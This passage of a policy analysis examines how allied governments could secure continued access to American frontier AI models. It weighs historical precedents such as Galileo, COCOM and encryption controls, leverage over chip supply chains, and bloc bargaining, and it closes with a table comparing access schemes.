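The history of satellite navigation suggests that a promise of access may not be enough, even if nobody breaks it. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo, while Russia restored GLONASS and China developed BeiDou. The three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that Europe did this despite decades of alliance with the United States. They think promises about AI are even harder to trust, because the models belong to private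 companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

A European frontier model would be harder to sustain than Galileo because a model can fall behind within months, while a navigation satellite stays useful for years. The Commission estimates that sovereign frontier AI would need hundreds of billions of euros of investment, and it expects public money to cover only part of that. Europe's decision to build Galileo as an alternative to GPS therefore helps explain why allies want their own frontier model, but it isn't evidence that they can afford one.

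During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called COCOM to decide together what technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. A similar committee for AI could give allies a say in restrictions and, in return, commit them to keeping the models from adversaries. But COCOM was set up to deny technology to outsiders, and membership of an AI committee like it would not by itself guarantee access to a model. COCOM also dealt with machines and blueprints, which a buyer kept after delivery, whereas a government can cut off access to a running model at any time.

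COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, still coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The German Marshall Fund thinks such arrangements are too slow for AI because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. A smaller group could act faster, but the countries left out would have the same complaint allies have now.

American controls on encryption are a more hopeful precedent for dependent states. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, much as open-weight models spread now. Companies lobbied against the rules, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000.

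A closed model is harder to copy because its weights stay on the company's servers. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that controls can do harm even as they fail. An ally that lost Mythos 5 in June could have waited about five months for a comparable open model, but by then the best closed models had improved.

Companies can also make promises. According to RUSI, Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. Going to court might help in a long dispute, but a company may have to obey an order while the court considers it.

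The strongest guarantee of access would be a sealed copy of a closed model stored in an allied country, where a trusted body could start it up if the United States cut off the service. This option would also carry the greatest security risk, because a theft of the model's weights could not be undone. The US government would be unlikely to agree to it.

### Chips, machines and markets

Allies would have more reason to trust an American promise of access if breaking it would harm the United States. These allies control several things that the American AI industry needs. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates chip production. Germany, Japan and South Korea also supply important inputs.

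The German Marshall Fund argues that export controls on frontier AI can't work without these countries. This is truer of chips than of closed models. The United States cut off Mythos 5 on its own, but it needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to keep the best chipmaking equipment from China. Allies could offer that cooperation in return for guaranteed access to frontier models for their defenders.

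Forethought, a research organisation, recommends a bargain of this kind, in which democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would help the United States compete with China and secure continued access to frontier AI in return. It also asks what Britain could realistically do if the United States refused.

Threats to withhold exports would be slower and less reliable. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, and a shortage might take years to appear, whereas a US order can shut down a model the same day. The Netherlands would also lose sales and invite retaliation, and Taiwan could hardly threaten the country it relies on for military support. This leverage is more useful for negotiating an agreement than for responding to a sudden cut-off.

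Countries without leverage could try to build it. In a separate paper, Chatham House suggests that middle powers specialise in one part of the AI supply chain until they become indispensable to others. Winter-Levy considers such leverage valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. But Taiwan's position in that supply chain rests on investments that began in the early 1980s, so a country that starts now will probably have little to bargain with when the next few models appear.

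Foreign customers also give their governments leverage, since American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. The EU could threaten to close its market to a company that refused to supply European defenders. Closing it would cost the company money but would also leave more Europeans without the model. A joint purchasing agreement would use the same market power without cutting off access.

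Only a few countries have these forms of leverage. Estonia and Portugal have no equivalent of ASML, so they would depend on the Netherlands to take a risk for them. Negotiating through the EU would make this easier, because the member states could share the burden of any American retaliation.

### The proposals compared

The ratings in the table are rough judgements and assume that each scheme works as its supporters intend.

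| Scheme | Speed | Fairness | Security | Credibility | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules with exemptions | Fast, if the list of defenders is ready | Good among allies, poor for others | Good: covers vetted defenders | Weak unless Congress makes them law | Moderate: Washington keeps control |
| Country tiers | Fast | Poor: ignores differences between organisations | Uneven within each tier | Weak: the 2025 version lasted four months | Moderate: the United States has done it before |
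| Independent body | Slow, unless it leaves routine cases to companies | Best, if all affected countries have a say | Good, if it can inspect users | Strong only if it binds the US government | Low |
| One regional agency | Slow to negotiate, faster afterwards | Good among member states | Few logins to guard, but one attractive target | Weak: depends on the supplier and Washington | High for testing, lower for defence |
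| Bargaining as a bloc | Slow | Good for members only | Depends on the deal | Better, if members can impose costs together | Moderate: members may make separate deals |

Combining these approaches could offset some of their weaknesses. Allies could negotiate as a bloc for published rules and exemptions, and regional agencies could help vet the defenders on the list. Washington would still make the final decision, but it would have agreed to the list in advance, so dropping a French grid operator would mean breaking an agreement with every member of the bloc.

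Most of these agreements and bodies are not yet in place. The G7's trusted-partner scheme, the transatlantic working group and the independent regulator have been proposed but have no members or staff. The Commission has announced the Blueprint and the testing platform, but its European evaluation capacity is not due until 2027.

Most existing arrangements concern testing. ENISA can evaluate Mythos 5, Britain and Canada are working together on evaluations, and the AI Office has its legal powers. OpenAI's work with NATO is the closest to a shared defensive scheme, but it involves only one AI company and does not cover member states' power and water companies.
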